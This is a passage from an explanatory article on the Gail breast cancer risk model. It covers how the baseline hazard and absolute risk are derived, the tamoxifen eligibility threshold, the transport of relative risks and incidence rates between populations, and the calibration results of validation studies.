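The formula works because the cases reflect the population's mix of risk factors, with each group's share weighted by its relative risk. Dividing by the relative risk removes that weighting. For example, a group with a relative risk of 4 has four times as many cases as it would at the baseline hazard, so each of its cases counts as a quarter of a case.

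In an invented example, the composite rate is 250 per 100,000 women a year, and the relative risk is 1 for 40% of the cases, 2 for another 40% and 4 for the remaining 20%.

| Relative risk | Share of cases | Share ÷ relative risk | Women, out of 100,000 | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.40 | 61,540 | 100 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.20 | 30,770 | 100 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.05 | 7,690 | 50 |
| Total | 100% | 0.65 | 100,000 | 250 |

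The third column adds up to 0.65, so the attributable risk is 35% and the baseline hazard is 250 × 0.65 = 162.5 per 100,000 a year. The analyst doesn't need to observe the fourth column, because it follows from the third. For example, women with a relative risk of 1 make up 0.40/0.65, or about 62%, of the population. As a check, 61,540 women at 162.5 per 100,000 have 100 cases a year, which matches the last column.

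An analyst who skipped this step and used the composite rate as the baseline would overstate every woman's hazard by about 54%, because 1/0.65 ≈ 1.54.

Even with the formula, the study needs controls to estimate the relative risks, unless the analyst takes those from elsewhere. Using the study's odds ratios in the formula also generally requires the disease to be rare, as Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* points out. Breast cancer is rare enough over a few years, since the registry rates are below 0.5% a year even at the highest ages.

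What the formula does avoid is relying on the controls to represent the population, which matched controls often do not.

However, the cases must be typical of cases in the population. Gail requires either the cases or the controls to represent the general population, unless a separate survey of risk factors is available. Suppose the investigator in the invented example had recruited at a clinic for women with a family history, and 20%, 40% and 40% of the cases there had relative risks of 1, 2 and 4. The formula would give 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.50 and a baseline of 125 instead of 162.5. Every woman's hazard would then be 23% too low, even if the relative risks were exactly right.

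This problem arose in *Breast cancer risk prediction in women aged 35–50 years*, which examined whether hormone levels improve the model. The study pooled several cohorts but left one, the Sister Study, out of the attributable risk calculation because every woman in it had a family history of breast cancer. Other analyses, such as *Risk Prediction for Breast, Endometrial, and Ovarian Cancer in White Women*, avoid depending on the cases by averaging the relative risks over a sample of all women.

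### Adding up the risk while other deaths occur

A woman's hazard of breast cancer is the baseline hazard multiplied by her relative risk. The last step is to turn that hazard into a probability over a given period. The calculation allows for competing risks, which here are deaths from other causes, because a woman who dies of something else can no longer develop breast cancer.

Gail illustrates the idea with a cohort of 1,000 women aged 30. In their thirties, one develops breast cancer and 15 die of something else, leaving 984. In their forties, 15 develop breast cancer and 30 die of something else, leaving 939. In their fifties, 20 more develop breast cancer. The absolute risk from age 30 to 60 is 36 out of 1,000, or 3.6%. If none of the women could die of anything else and the chance of breast cancer in each decade stayed the same, the risk would be 3.7%. Pfeiffer calls this hypothetical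 quantity the pure risk.

The Gail model does the same sum continuously. For a woman who is now aged a and free of breast cancer, the absolute risk over the next τ years is

absolute risk = ∫ from a to a + τ of h₁(t) r(t) × exp{−∫ from a to t of [h₁(u) r(u) + h₂(u)] du} dt.

Here r(t) is her relative risk at age t, and h₂ is the hazard of death from causes other than breast cancer. The formula has the following parts:

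- h₁(t) r(t) dt is the probability that she develops breast cancer in a very short interval at age t, if she is still alive and free of it.
- The exponential is the probability that she gets to age t without either developing breast cancer or dying of something else. It is the product of the chance of avoiding breast cancer and the chance of surviving everything else.
- The outer integral adds up the chances for every moment between ages a and a + τ.

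A higher relative risk raises a woman's chance of developing breast cancer at each moment, but it also lowers her chance of still being free of the disease later on, so her absolute risk rises slightly less than proportionally.

In practice, analysts treat the hazards as constant within five-year age bands. The integral over one band then has an exact solution. Writing k for the woman's hazard of breast cancer, h₁r, and c for her hazard of death from other causes,

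five-year risk = k/(k + c) × [1 − exp(−5(k + c))].

The bracketed term is the probability that one of the two events happens within five years, and k/(k + c) is the probability that the first event is breast cancer.

In the invented example, suppose that deaths from other causes occur at a rate of 300 per 100,000 a year.

| Relative risk | Breast cancer hazard per 100,000 a year | Five-year absolute risk | Five-year risk ignoring other deaths |
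|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162.5 | 0.80% | 0.81% |
| 2 | 325 | 1.60% | 1.61% |
| 4 | 650 | 3.17% | 3.20% |

For the last row, k + c is 950 per 100,000, or 0.0095 a year. The bracket is 1 − exp(−0.0475) = 0.0464, and 650/950 of that is 3.17%. The average of the three absolute risks, weighted by the number of women in each group, is 1.23%, the same as the formula gives for the average woman using the composite rate of 250. The method therefore reproduces the overall rate the analyst put in, and the relative risks only divide it among the women.

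The model uses the same death rate for all women of a given age. This is a simplification, because a woman with a serious heart condition is less likely than others her age to live long enough to develop breast cancer.

Which deaths count as competing events depends on the outcome. *CBCRisk-Mastectomy* uses the same method to estimate the risk that a woman who has had cancer in one breast will develop it in the other. Death from the first breast cancer is a competing event here because it rules out a second cancer.

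### The version for invasive cancer

The 1989 model predicts all breast cancer, including in situ cancer, in which the abnormal cells have not spread into surrounding tissue. Its incidence rates came from women in the screening project, who tended to come back for regular examinations. Gail and colleagues therefore thought the estimates were most reliable for women who planned to be examined about once a year.

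Statisticians later produced a version for invasive cancer only. They kept the relative risks from the screening project but took new composite rates from SEER, the NCI's Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results programme, which collects data from US cancer registries. In *Validation studies for models projecting the risk of invasive and total breast cancer incidence*, Costantino, Gail and colleagues (1999) call the original version model 1 and the invasive-only version model 2. Among women in a drug trial, model 1 predicted too few cancers and model 2 predicted about the right number.

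Gao and colleagues report that the invasive version uses composite rates for white women from 1983 to 1987 and an attributable risk of 0.4771 below age 50 and 0.4736 from age 50. The baseline hazard is therefore a little over half the composite rate, and the mean relative risk is about 1.9 at all ages. A woman whose only risk factor is having had her first child after 30 may worry when she hears that her risk is 1.9 times the baseline, but that is about average for her age.

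These rates allow a longer forecast. Gail's example is a 40-year-old woman who has no children, has never had a biopsy and had her first period at 14. Her mother had breast cancer. Her relative risk is 2.76. The table covers her forecast to age 70, with rates per 100,000 a year.

| Age | Composite rate | Her hazard | Other deaths | Chance of reaching this band alive and free of breast cancer | Risk added in this band |
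|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–44 | 127 | 182 | 131 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 45–49 | 187 | 269 | 218 | 98% | 1.3% |
| 50–54 | 221 | 321 | 366 | 96% | 1.5% |
| 55–59 | 272 | 395 | 585 | 93% | 1.8% |
| 60–64 | 335 | 486 | 944 | 88% | 2.1% |
| 65–69 | 392 | 569 | 1,503 | 82% | 2.2% |

The risk added in each band is the result of the five-year formula multiplied by the chance of reaching that band. These added risks total 9.8%. Gail's slides give 11.6% for the same woman, presumably because that figure uses the 1989 rates, which include in situ cancers.

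If no one died of other causes, her risk would be 10.5%, so competing deaths make a modest difference up to age 70. They matter much more at older ages, when they are more common. At 80, a woman with the same relative risk has a five-year risk of 2.7%, compared with 3.2% if the analyst ignores other deaths.

The switch at age 50 can make a woman's estimated hazard fall as she gets older. For a woman who has had one biopsy and has no other risk factors, the hazard falls from 166 per 100,000 a year the day before her 50th birthday to 148 the day after, although the composite rate rises from 187 to 221. Her relative risk drops abruptly from 1.70 to 1.27, but the real association presumably changes more gradually with age. A five-year forecast that starts at 47 or 48 combines hazards from before and after the switch.

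### Where the 1.66% threshold came from

The Breast Cancer Prevention Trial, which began in 1992, tested whether the drug tamoxifen could prevent breast cancer in women at increased risk. According to *Holland-Frei Cancer Medicine* (2003), women could enter if they were 60 or over, were 35 to 59 with a five-year Gail model risk of at least 1.66%, or had a history of lobular carcinoma in situ, a breast abnormality that raises the risk of invasive cancer.

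The 1.66% threshold roughly matches the five-year risk of an average woman in her early sixties. The NCI describes the entry requirement for a later trial, which compared tamoxifen with raloxifene, as a risk at least as high as that of an average woman aged 60 to 64. The SEER rate for that age group is 334.8 per 100,000 a year, which gives a five-year risk of 1 − exp(−5 × 0.003348) = 1.66%, or 1.62% after accounting for deaths from other causes. The first trial's rule therefore admitted younger women whose risk had reached that of an average woman at 60.

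Because the threshold is an absolute risk, the relative risk a woman needs to reach it depends on her age. With the SEER rates, she needs a relative risk of about 9.7 at age 35, 5.1 at 40, 2.9 at 50 and 2.4 at 55. Women aged 60 or over were eligible regardless of their risk. A 60-year-old at the lowest level of every risk factor has a five-year risk of about 0.9%, roughly half of what the trial required of a 59-year-old.

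The trial enrolled 13,388 women, and tamoxifen reduced the incidence of invasive breast cancer by 49%. *Estimates of the number of US women who could benefit from tamoxifen* (2003) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration then approved the drug for prevention in women aged 35 or over with a five-year risk of at least 1.67%. Investigators had originally chosen that threshold to select participants for the trial.

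A woman whose five-year risk reaches 1.67%, the average for a 60-year-old, may still lose more from tamoxifen than she gains. The drug also increases the risk of endometrial cancer, stroke and pulmonary embolism, and these risks rise with age. Gail (2010), in a journal editorial, advises doctors to think critically before they apply the 1.67% threshold. He argues that a woman under 50 with that risk stands to benefit, but that for a woman in her sixties, the benefit outweighs the side effects only at a higher breast cancer risk.

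Pfeiffer calculated how high a woman's risk of breast cancer must be for tamoxifen to do more good than harm. For 100,000 women in their early fifties who have not had a hysterectomy, tamoxifen raises the yearly number of life-threatening events other than breast cancer from 343 to about 708, an increase of 365. If the drug prevents 49% of breast cancers and every event counts equally, the benefit exceeds the harm only when the yearly risk of breast cancer is above 365/0.49 = 744 per 100,000. That is about 3.7% over five years, more than twice the risk that qualified a woman for the trial.

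The answer would change if doctors gave a stroke more or less weight than a breast cancer. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) says in its 2013 guidance, *Breast cancer medications for risk reduction*, that women with a five-year risk of 3% or more are generally more likely to benefit from tamoxifen or raloxifene. Doctors need an absolute risk to apply either threshold, so an error in the composite rate or the attributable risk can change which women qualify, even if all the relative risks are right.

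## Which outside rates can properly be joined to which study?

The invasive version of the Gail model joins relative risks from a screening project to incidence rates from SEER. Such a combination gives correct absolute risks only under four conditions:

- The study and the registry count the same disease.
- Everyone in the registry's denominator could get that disease.
- The study's relative risks also hold in the registry's population.
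- The analyst knows the mix of risk factors in that population, either directly or from its cases.

The definition of the disease is the easiest condition to check. If a fifth of the cancers in a registry rate are in situ, a forecast of invasive cancer that uses this rate will be 25% too high for every woman. The invasive Gail model avoids this error, but its relative risks come from a study that also included in situ cases, so the model assumes that the risk factors have similar associations with in situ and invasive cancer.

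### Women who no longer have the organ

SEER calculates endometrial and ovarian cancer rates by dividing the number of cases at a given age by the total number of women that age. A woman who has had a hysterectomy can't get endometrial cancer, but she is still in the denominator. The published endometrial cancer rate is therefore too low for women who still have a uterus.

*Risk Prediction for Breast, Endometrial, and Ovarian Cancer in White Women* covers women aged 50 and over. It divides each SEER rate by the share of women who still have the organ, because the SEER population counts include women who have had it removed. The hysterectomy figures come from a health survey of the areas the registries cover, and the figures for removal of both ovaries come from a national survey. The rates below are per 100,000 women a year.

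| Age | Endometrial, published | Endometrial, corrected | Ovarian, published | Ovarian, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–54 | 50.5 | 76.2 | 25.9 | 32.2 |
| 60–64 | 97.4 | 174.7 | 43.5 | 59.3 |
| 70–74 | 109.0 | 200.0 | 56.2 | 73.1 |

About 56% of women aged 60 to 64 still have a uterus. The published endometrial cancer rate counts all women in its denominator, so it would understate the risk for women with a uterus by about 44%.

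The relative risks came from two large cohorts, not a case-control study, and the analysts also excluded women without the relevant organ from those cohorts. The attributable risk was 0.81 for endometrial cancer and 0.43 for ovarian cancer. As a result, the baseline hazards at ages 60 to 64 are almost equal, at about 33 and 34 per 100,000 a year, although the corrected endometrial rate is three times the ovarian rate. A woman may have a hysterectomy during the forecast period, so the supplementary material also gives rates for a version that treats hysterectomy as a competing risk.

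The analysts tested both models on the Nurses' Health Study, a separate US cohort. The ovarian model predicted 406 cancers and 377 occurred, a difference that could be due to chance. The endometrial model predicted 637, but 532 occurred. The analysts attribute this excess to the nurses' unusually low rate of endometrial cancer. Without the hysterectomy correction, the model would have predicted only about 350 to 420.

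They also describe the relative risks among the nurses as very similar to those in the model, but one clearly differed. For women with a body mass index of 25 or over, each step up in the duration of hormone therapy multiplied the risk of endometrial cancer by 1.15 in the original cohorts and by 2.43 among the nurses, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Among nurses who had used hormones for ten years or more, the model predicted 21 cancers and 42 occurred.

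### When relative risks carry over

Epidemiologists borrow relative risks because they expect them to vary less between populations than absolute risks do. *Risk Projection for Time-to-event Outcome Leveraging Summary Statistics With Source Individual-level Data* (2020) points out that a cohort of healthy people has a lower baseline risk than the general population. The cohort's own rates would therefore be too low for most people, even if every relative risk were right.

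*Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures* (Robertson, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a lung cancer screening trial that compared CT scans with chest X-rays in 51,274 current and former heavy smokers. The target population was 951 people in a national survey who met the trial's main entry criteria and had no access to CT screening. The trial's death risks, adjusted for age, smoking and illnesses, underestimated the survey group's six-year mortality by about 7 percentage points. The analysts then multiplied the survey group's own mortality without CT screening by the trial's risk ratio, and estimated that CT screening would lower six-year mortality by 1.23 percentage points.

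By construction, the risk ratio method matches the survey's mortality without CT screening. The study therefore shows that the absolute risks did not carry over, but not that the risk ratio did. Robertson and colleagues argue for the ratio more generally, because carrying it over requires adjusting only for the factors that change the ratio. These are usually far fewer than the factors that affect mortality and differ between the populations, all of which an analyst must adjust for to carry over absolute risks.

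Hazard ratios, which Gail-type models use, need more care. In the simulations of *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials* (2026), risk ratios carried over once the analysis accounted for differences in how well the treatment worked. Hazard ratios could still fail to carry over if another strong risk factor was more common in one population. High-risk people fall ill first, and they do so faster in the group with the higher hazard. Those left in that group are increasingly low-risk, which pulls the overall hazard ratio towards 1. The size of this shift depends on how many people were high-risk at the start. The same paper cites a 2024 review which found that relative treatment effects often differ between populations with different baseline risks.

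Both 2026 papers are about treatments, but there is also some evidence on breast cancer risk factors. *Development and external validation of a breast cancer absolute risk prediction model* (Han, Lv and colleagues, 2021) compared urban and rural women in a Chinese cohort. China's breast cancer incidence in 2015 was 54.3 per 100,000 in urban areas and 34.5 in rural areas. The relative risks in the cohort were nevertheless similar for both groups, so the analysts used one set of relative risks with separate urban and rural incidence rates.

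### Two ways to find the baseline hazard

The Gail model calculates the baseline hazard using the population's mean relative risk, which it estimates from the cases with the formula of Bruzzi and colleagues. The iCARE software (Pal Choudhury, Maas and colleagues, 2020) instead calculates this mean from a reference sample of the general population.

iCARE needs a set of relative risks, the incidence rate at each age, and a dataset listing the risk factors of individuals who represent the population. Users can add death rates from other causes. The software calculates each person's relative risk, averages the results and divides the composite rate by the average. This is only a first approximation, because people at high risk tend to fall ill earlier, so the mean relative risk among those still at risk declines slightly with age. iCARE uses its first estimate of the baseline hazard to work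 out who would remain at each age, recalculates the mean and repeats the process.

The case-based formula suits an analyst who has a representative group of cases but no good survey of the population. A reference sample is more convenient for moving a model to a new country, because the analyst needs a survey there but no new cases. If the mix of risk factors in either source is wrong, every forecast will shift.

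In the invented example from the Gail model, the composite rate was 250 per 100,000 a year, and about 62%, 31% and 8% of women had relative risks of 1, 2 and 4. Suppose the analyst instead takes these shares from a reference sample of healthy volunteers (80%, 16% and 4%) or clinic patients (50%, 30% and 20%).

| Reference sample | Mean relative risk | Baseline hazard | Hazard at relative risk 4 | Predicted cases per 100,000 women |
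|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 1.54 | 162.5 | 650 | 250 |
| Healthy volunteers | 1.28 | 195 | 781 | 300 |
| Clinic patients | 1.90 | 132 | 526 | 202 |

Using the volunteers makes every forecast 20% too high, and using the clinic patients makes every forecast 19% too low. Neither error changes the order of the women from lowest to highest risk, so a test of how well the model ranks them would not reveal it.

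A wrong relative risk distorts the difference between exposed and unexposed women, and it can also distort the total. Suppose half the women in a population with a composite rate of 300 have a risk factor whose true relative risk is 1.2, but the study's estimate is 2. With a representative reference sample, the model predicts 400 for exposed women and 200 for unexposed women, when the true rates are 327 and 273, but the total is still correct. With the case-based formula and representative cases, the wrong relative risk also distorts the attributable risk, so the predictions become 436 and 218 and the total is 9% too high.

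A good reference sample can be hard to find because few surveys record every risk factor in the same people. Pal Choudhury and colleagues simulated theirs from two US national surveys, and they allow users to assume that some risk factors are independent. If two factors each double the risk and each affects half the population, the mean relative risk is 2.25 if they are independent, but 2.5 if the same people have both. Wrongly assuming independence in the second case would make the baseline hazard 11% too high.

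Surveys rarely include genetic tests either, so iCARE can simulate genetic variants from their published frequencies. It then lowers the relative risk for family history, because part of that association comes from the same variants. If a woman does not know one of her risk factors, the software averages over people in the reference sample whose known factors give a similar score. Balasubramanian, Pal Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Wasm-iCARE*, rewrote the program to run in a web browser, so that health data stay on the user's device.

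A model can predict the correct total number of cases and still be wrong for some risk groups. Pal Choudhury and colleagues tested iCARE on simulated women whose cancer rates differed from SEER's. With the SEER rates, the overall E/O ratio was 0.97, close to the ideal of 1, but a test across ten risk groups showed significant errors. They attribute these errors to the mismatch in rates and report that the model was well calibrated on average when it used the rates used to generate the simulated data.

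### Models for other populations

*Representative Pure Risk Estimation by Using Data from Epidemiologic Studies* (2022) notes that most epidemiological studies under-represent minorities, so a model may have to combine several sources to estimate their risks accurately. In *Projecting Individualized Absolute Invasive Breast Cancer Risk in African American Women* (2007), Gail, Costantino and colleagues rebuilt the Gail model with data from the CARE study of 1,607 African American women with invasive breast cancer and 1,647 controls. For China, Han and colleagues used a national cohort. In *Risk prediction for breast Cancer in Han Chinese women* (2019), Wang, Liu and colleagues joined a case-control study in Shandong province to rates from the city of Taixing.

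| Population | Relative risks | Attributable risk | Incidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American women | CARE case-control study | CARE study | SEER, African American women |
| Chinese women | China Kadoorie Biobank cohort | Same cohort | National cancer registry, 2014 |
| Women in Taixing | Shandong case-control study | Probably the Shandong study | Taixing cancer surveillance system |

The CARE study gave lower relative risks for family history and biopsies than the original Gail model, but the CARE model usually gave higher absolute risks. The CARE model's attributable risk was also lower, which leaves more of the composite rate in the baseline hazard. Among African American women screened for the trial of tamoxifen and raloxifene, an estimated 30.3% reached the 1.66% threshold with the CARE model, compared with 14.5% with the Gail model. The CARE model's predictions agreed well with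 the cancers observed in the Women's Health Initiative, a separate US study, except that the model underestimated risk for women who had had a biopsy.

Attributable risk can vary within one country. In the Chinese model, it was 0.74 for urban women under 50 and 0.63 for rural women under 50, so the baseline hazard was 26% of the composite rate for urban women and 37% for rural women. Using the rural figure for urban women would overstate all their risks by 42%.

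Han and colleagues developed the model in 300,824 women and tested it in a separate cohort of 73,203 women in Shanghai. With national rates, the model predicted 1,320 cancers in the Shanghai cohort, but 1,409 occurred. Using Shanghai's own rates raised the ratio of expected to observed cancers (E/O) from 0.94 to 1.01. The mismatch between national and local rates plausibly explains the error in the total, but it does not explain the errors in every group, although the analysts conclude that it was the only cause. With national rates, the model already predicted 35% too many cancers among women with two or more close relatives who had had cancer, and higher local rates would increase that excess. A more likely cause of the excess is that the cohort recorded a family history of any cancer, not breast cancer specifically.

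The Asian American version of the Gail model predicted 89% too many cancers in the national cohort and 16% too many in Shanghai. With Chinese incidence rates in place of its US ones, it predicted 6% too few in the national cohort and 33% too few in Shanghai. Local incidence rates are therefore not always enough if the rest of the model comes from another population.

The Taixing model depends on a much smaller study, with 328 patients from one hospital and 656 controls of similar age from the same areas. Of these, 58% of the cases and 30% of the controls had had an abortion, an unadjusted odds ratio of 3.3. In the Taixing cohort, which answered the questionnaire before follow-up began, the figures were 32% for women who later developed breast cancer and 27% for the others, an odds ratio of 1.3 (95% interval about 0.6 to 2.7). Recall bias in Shandong, the choice of cases or controls, or a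 real difference between the two places could explain the gap, but in any case the relative risk from Shandong does not seem to apply in Taixing.

Wang and colleagues write in one sentence that the attributable risk came from the Taixing cohort, but their results list the value, 0.78, under the Shandong study. The published frequencies suggest that Shandong is correct. If the six risk factors are independent, the case-based formula gives 0.78 for the Shandong cases and 0.66 for the 34 Taixing cases.

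Averaging the relative risks over the other women in the Taixing cohort, as iCARE would, gives about 0.74. The baseline hazard would then be roughly a fifth higher, and the E/O ratio in Taixing would rise from the reported 1.03 to about 1.2. The reported ratio has a 95% interval of 0.74 to 1.49, so 34 cancers are too few to show which attributable risk is better.

### Second cancers after a mastectomy

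Women who have a breast removed because of cancer sometimes choose to have the healthy one removed too. *CBCRisk-Mastectomy*, a preprint from May 2026, presents a Gail-type model to help them decide.

The relative and attributable risks come from a network of US breast imaging registries. The analysts compared 665 mastectomy patients who later developed cancer in the other breast with 1,995 who did not, matched on race, year of diagnosis and length of follow-up. The composite rates come from 445,266 mastectomy patients in SEER, of whom 15,984 developed a second cancer.

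The two sources define a second cancer slightly differently. The imaging registries count cancers diagnosed from six months after the first diagnosis, but SEER does not give the month of diagnosis, so the analysts required a gap of at least a year in the SEER data. Requiring a year in both sources would have excluded 79 of their 665 cases. The periods also differ, since the women in the imaging registries had their first cancer between 1995 and 2009 and the SEER data run from 2000 to 2021.

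A 52-year-old with the most common value for each risk factor has a five-year risk of 1.06%. For a woman of the same age with many of the risk factors, the model gives 20.5%, with a 95% interval from 9.5% to 42.9%. An earlier model for all breast cancer patients, CBCRisk, gives her 5.4%.

The new model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.62 in cross-validation, which tests a model on participants left out of the fitting. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen case a higher risk than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is no better than chance. CBCRisk scored 0.58 for the same women, but the 95% intervals overlap. The comparison is also not entirely like for like, because the analysts statistically imputed missing answers for the new model but kept them as "unknown" for CBCRisk. Body mass index, for example, was missing for 76% of the cases.

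The AUC is a poor check on the absolute risks, because doubling every woman's hazard would barely change it. The matched data also cannot be used to check whether the model predicts the right number of cancers, because the analysts fixed the share of cases at one in four. *CBCRisk-Mastectomy* therefore recommends validating the model in outside data before doctors use it.

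## How closely have the predicted risks matched the cancers that occurred?

To check a model's absolute risks, researchers apply the model to a cohort of women without breast cancer, add up their predicted risks and compare the total with the number of cancers that occur. A model is well calibrated if the two numbers agree, both overall and among women with similar predicted risks. A ratio of expected to observed cancers (E/O) above 1 means that the model predicted too many cancers.

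Discrimination is a separate property, which is how well a model ranks women who develop cancer above women who do not. Researchers measure it with the AUC or the concordance statistic (C), a version of the AUC for follow-up data. A perfect ranking scores 1 on either.

The invented population of 100,000 women from the Gail model calculation shows how different the two properties are. If its rates and relative risks are exactly right, 1,231 of the women develop breast cancer within five years. The table compares the correct predictions with two faulty sets.

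| | Correct hazards | Every hazard doubled | Average risk for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk at relative risk 1 | 0.80% | 1.60% | 1.23% |
| Predicted risk at relative risk 2 | 1.60% | 3.17% | 1.23% |
| Predicted risk at relative risk 4 | 3.17% | 6.25% | 1.23% |
| Expected cancers | 1,231 | 2,442 | 1,231 |
| E/O | 1.00 | 1.98 | 1.00 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Doubling every hazard ruins the calibration but leaves the AUC at 0.62, because every woman keeps her place in the ranking. If the women were of different ages, a few with almost equal risks could change places, because doubling the hazard does not raise every absolute risk by exactly the same proportion. Giving every woman the average risk predicts the right total number of cancers but cannot rank the women by risk.

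Even the correct model has an AUC of only 0.62, because the risk factors differ only modestly between women who develop cancer and women who don't. A low AUC therefore does not mean that someone has made a mistake.

A case-control study can measure discrimination because the AUC compares a random case with a random control and does not depend on how many of each the investigator recruited. In *Threshold-Based Overlap of Breast Cancer High-Risk Classification*, a case-control study of 180,398 women, the Gail model's AUC among women of European ancestry was at best about 0.55 below age 50 and 0.56 from age 50. Measuring calibration requires a cohort or external incidence rates. *Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators using a case-control study* therefore describes its E/O comparisons as only relative and not a formal test of absolute risk in the population.

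### Tests in American cohorts

In *Validation studies for models projecting the risk*, Costantino and colleagues used the placebo arm of the Breast Cancer Prevention Trial, so tamoxifen could not have lowered the number of cancers. The 5,969 white women they studied were aged 35 or over, had annual screening and were followed for an average of 48.4 months. For the invasive version of the Gail model, the ratio of expected to observed cancers (E/O) was 1.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.21. The ratio was 0.93 for women under 50, 1.13 for women in their fifties and 1.05 for older women, and chance could explain each of these differences from 1.

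The overall interval is about as wide as one would expect from only about 150 cancers, so the trial could not rule out a 10% error in either direction. For the 1989 version, which includes in situ cancers, the ratio was 0.84 overall and 0.66 among women aged 60 or over.

Rockhill, Spiegelman and colleagues (2001) tested the version of the model for invasive cancer more precisely in the Nurses' Health Study, applying it to 82,109 white nurses aged 45 to 71 and following them for five years. The E/O ratio was 0.94 (confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99), so the model predicted slightly fewer cancers than occurred. The concordance statistic was 0.58, which means that if one of two nurses of similar age developed breast cancer and the other did not, the model gave the higher risk to the nurse who developed it about 58% of the time.

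The model did worse in the Women's Health Initiative, a study of postmenopausal women aged 50 to 79. In *Predicting Risk of Breast Cancer in Postmenopausal Women by Hormone Receptor Status*, Chlebowski, Anderson and colleagues (2007) compared five-year predictions for 147,916 women with the cancers that occurred.

| Predicted five-year risk | Expected cancers | Observed cancers | E/O |
|---|---|---|---|
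| Up to 1.09% | 251 | 399 | 0.63 |
| 1.09–1.37% | 377 | 568 | 0.66 |
| 1.37–1.68% | 440 | 593 | 0.74 |
| 1.68–2.16% | 559 | 733 | 0.76 |
| Over 2.16% | 935 | 943 | 0.99 |
| All women | 2,562 | 3,236 | 0.79 |

(The published table gives 81.7% for the fourth group, but its own counts give 76%.)

Each row covers about a fifth of the women. The model's predictions were too low on average and too spread out: it predicted 3.7 times as many cancers in the highest-risk fifth as in the lowest, but only 2.4 times as many occurred. These two errors cancel out in the highest fifth, which is why the predictions there seem accurate. If the analyst raised every prediction by 26% to correct the total, the model would predict 25% too many cancers in the highest fifth and 21% too few in the lowest. A better incidence rate can correct the total but not the spread, which depends on the relative risks.

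### The same relative risks with newer incidence rates

One likely reason for the low totals is that the invasive version used SEER rates from 1983 to 1987, and breast cancer incidence changed during the 1990s. To test this, Schonfeld, Pee and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of changing breast cancer incidence rates*, applied the model to white postmenopausal women in two cohorts, the NIH-AARP Diet and Health Study and the Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian Cancer Screening Trial (PLCO). They then kept the relative risks but replaced the old incidence rates with SEER rates from 1995 to 2003.

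| Cohort | Follow-up | E/O with 1983–87 rates (95% interval) | E/O with 1995–2003 rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH-AARP | 1995–2003 | 0.87 (0.85–0.89) | 1.03 (1.00–1.05) |
| PLCO | 1993–2006 | 0.86 (0.82–0.90) | 1.01 (0.97–1.06) |

The newer rates raised the expected number of cancers by about 18% in both cohorts, almost exactly the old model's shortfall. This is the clearest test of the external rates, because the women, their cancers and the relative risks were the same in both calculations. The new rates came from registries rather than from the cohorts, so the expected and observed totals were not guaranteed to agree.

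The update also affected who might be offered treatment. Of the women aged 50 to 55 at the start, 13% to 14% had a five-year risk below the 1.66% threshold for tamoxifen or raloxifene with the old rates but reached it with the new ones. If every risk rose by 18%, these would be the women whose old estimates were between about 1.4% and 1.66%. The two calculations differed only in the years of the registry data.

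However, newer rates do not always give more accurate predictions. When Schonfeld and colleagues looked only at cancers in PLCO from 2003 to 2006, the old model was well calibrated again. The American Cancer Society reports that incidence among white women in the US dropped by about 7% between 2002 and 2003. Many women had stopped taking hormone therapy after the Women's Health Initiative linked combined therapy to breast cancer in July 2002.

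A 7% drop in incidence would raise an E/O ratio of 0.86 to about 0.92, so it probably explains only part of the change, unless the drop was larger among the postmenopausal women in PLCO. The updated model predicts higher risks, so it would presumably have overestimated the number of cancers in those years. Forecasts apply past rates to future years, so even a model with the latest registry data can be wrong when incidence changes suddenly.

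### Relative risks that spread the predictions too far

In the Breast Cancer Prevention Trial, the invasive version predicted the right total but tended to predict too many cancers among the women at highest risk and too few among those at lowest risk. This pattern is common. *Prospective validation of the NCI Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool (Gail Model)*, a study of 40,000 Australian women, reported 564 cancers where the model had predicted 612, an E/O ratio of 1.09. Almost all the excess came from the tenth of women with the highest predicted risks, whose E/O ratio was 1.65 (95% interval 1.33 to 2.07).

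A study in the Spanish province of Navarre suggests why this happens. In *Recalibration of the Gail model for predicting invasive breast cancer risk*, Pastor-Barriuso, Ascunce and colleagues (2013) followed 54,649 women from a screening programme for an average of 7.7 years. The original model predicted about 1,216 invasive cancers, but 835 occurred, an E/O ratio of 1.46. The researchers then kept the Gail relative risks but used incidence rates, death rates and the mix of risk factors among cases from Navarre. The E/O ratio fell to 1.00, and the share of women above the 1.67% threshold fell from 25.6% to 4.1%. The concordance statistic remained at 0.544.

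The exact match between the predicted and observed totals is weaker evidence than the agreement in the American cohorts, because the local rates came from the same women whose cancers the model was used to predict. The recalibrated model still predicted too few cancers among women at low risk and too many among women at high risk, because most risk factors had weaker associations with breast cancer in Navarre than in the Gail model. For a woman who had her first child between 25 and 29, or had no children, the Gail model gives a relative risk of 2.76 with one affected relative and 4.91 with two or more. The Navarre estimates were 1.72 and 2.39.

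Pastor-Barriuso and colleagues also built a new model with relative risks estimated in Navarre. These improved the calibration, and the predictions matched the observed cancers well across all levels of risk. But the model used the same few questions as the Gail model and was no better at distinguishing women who developed cancer from those who did not, with a concordance statistic of 0.542.

### Validations published in 2025 and 2026

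A 2018 meta-analysis, *Assessment of performance of the Gail model for predicting breast cancer risk*, pooled 29 results and found an average E/O ratio of 1.16. Chance explained very little of the variation between studies, so the average is a poor guide to how the model will perform in any particular population.

The largest recent comparison is *Performance of general-population breast cancer risk prediction models in an international consortium*, a preprint from August 2026. Brantley, Ahearn and colleagues (2026) combined individual data from 21 cohorts in North America, Europe and Australia, so the comparison does not depend on how each study's results were reported. They applied five models to 1,595,977 women aged 20 to 75, of whom 19,062 developed invasive breast cancer within five years.

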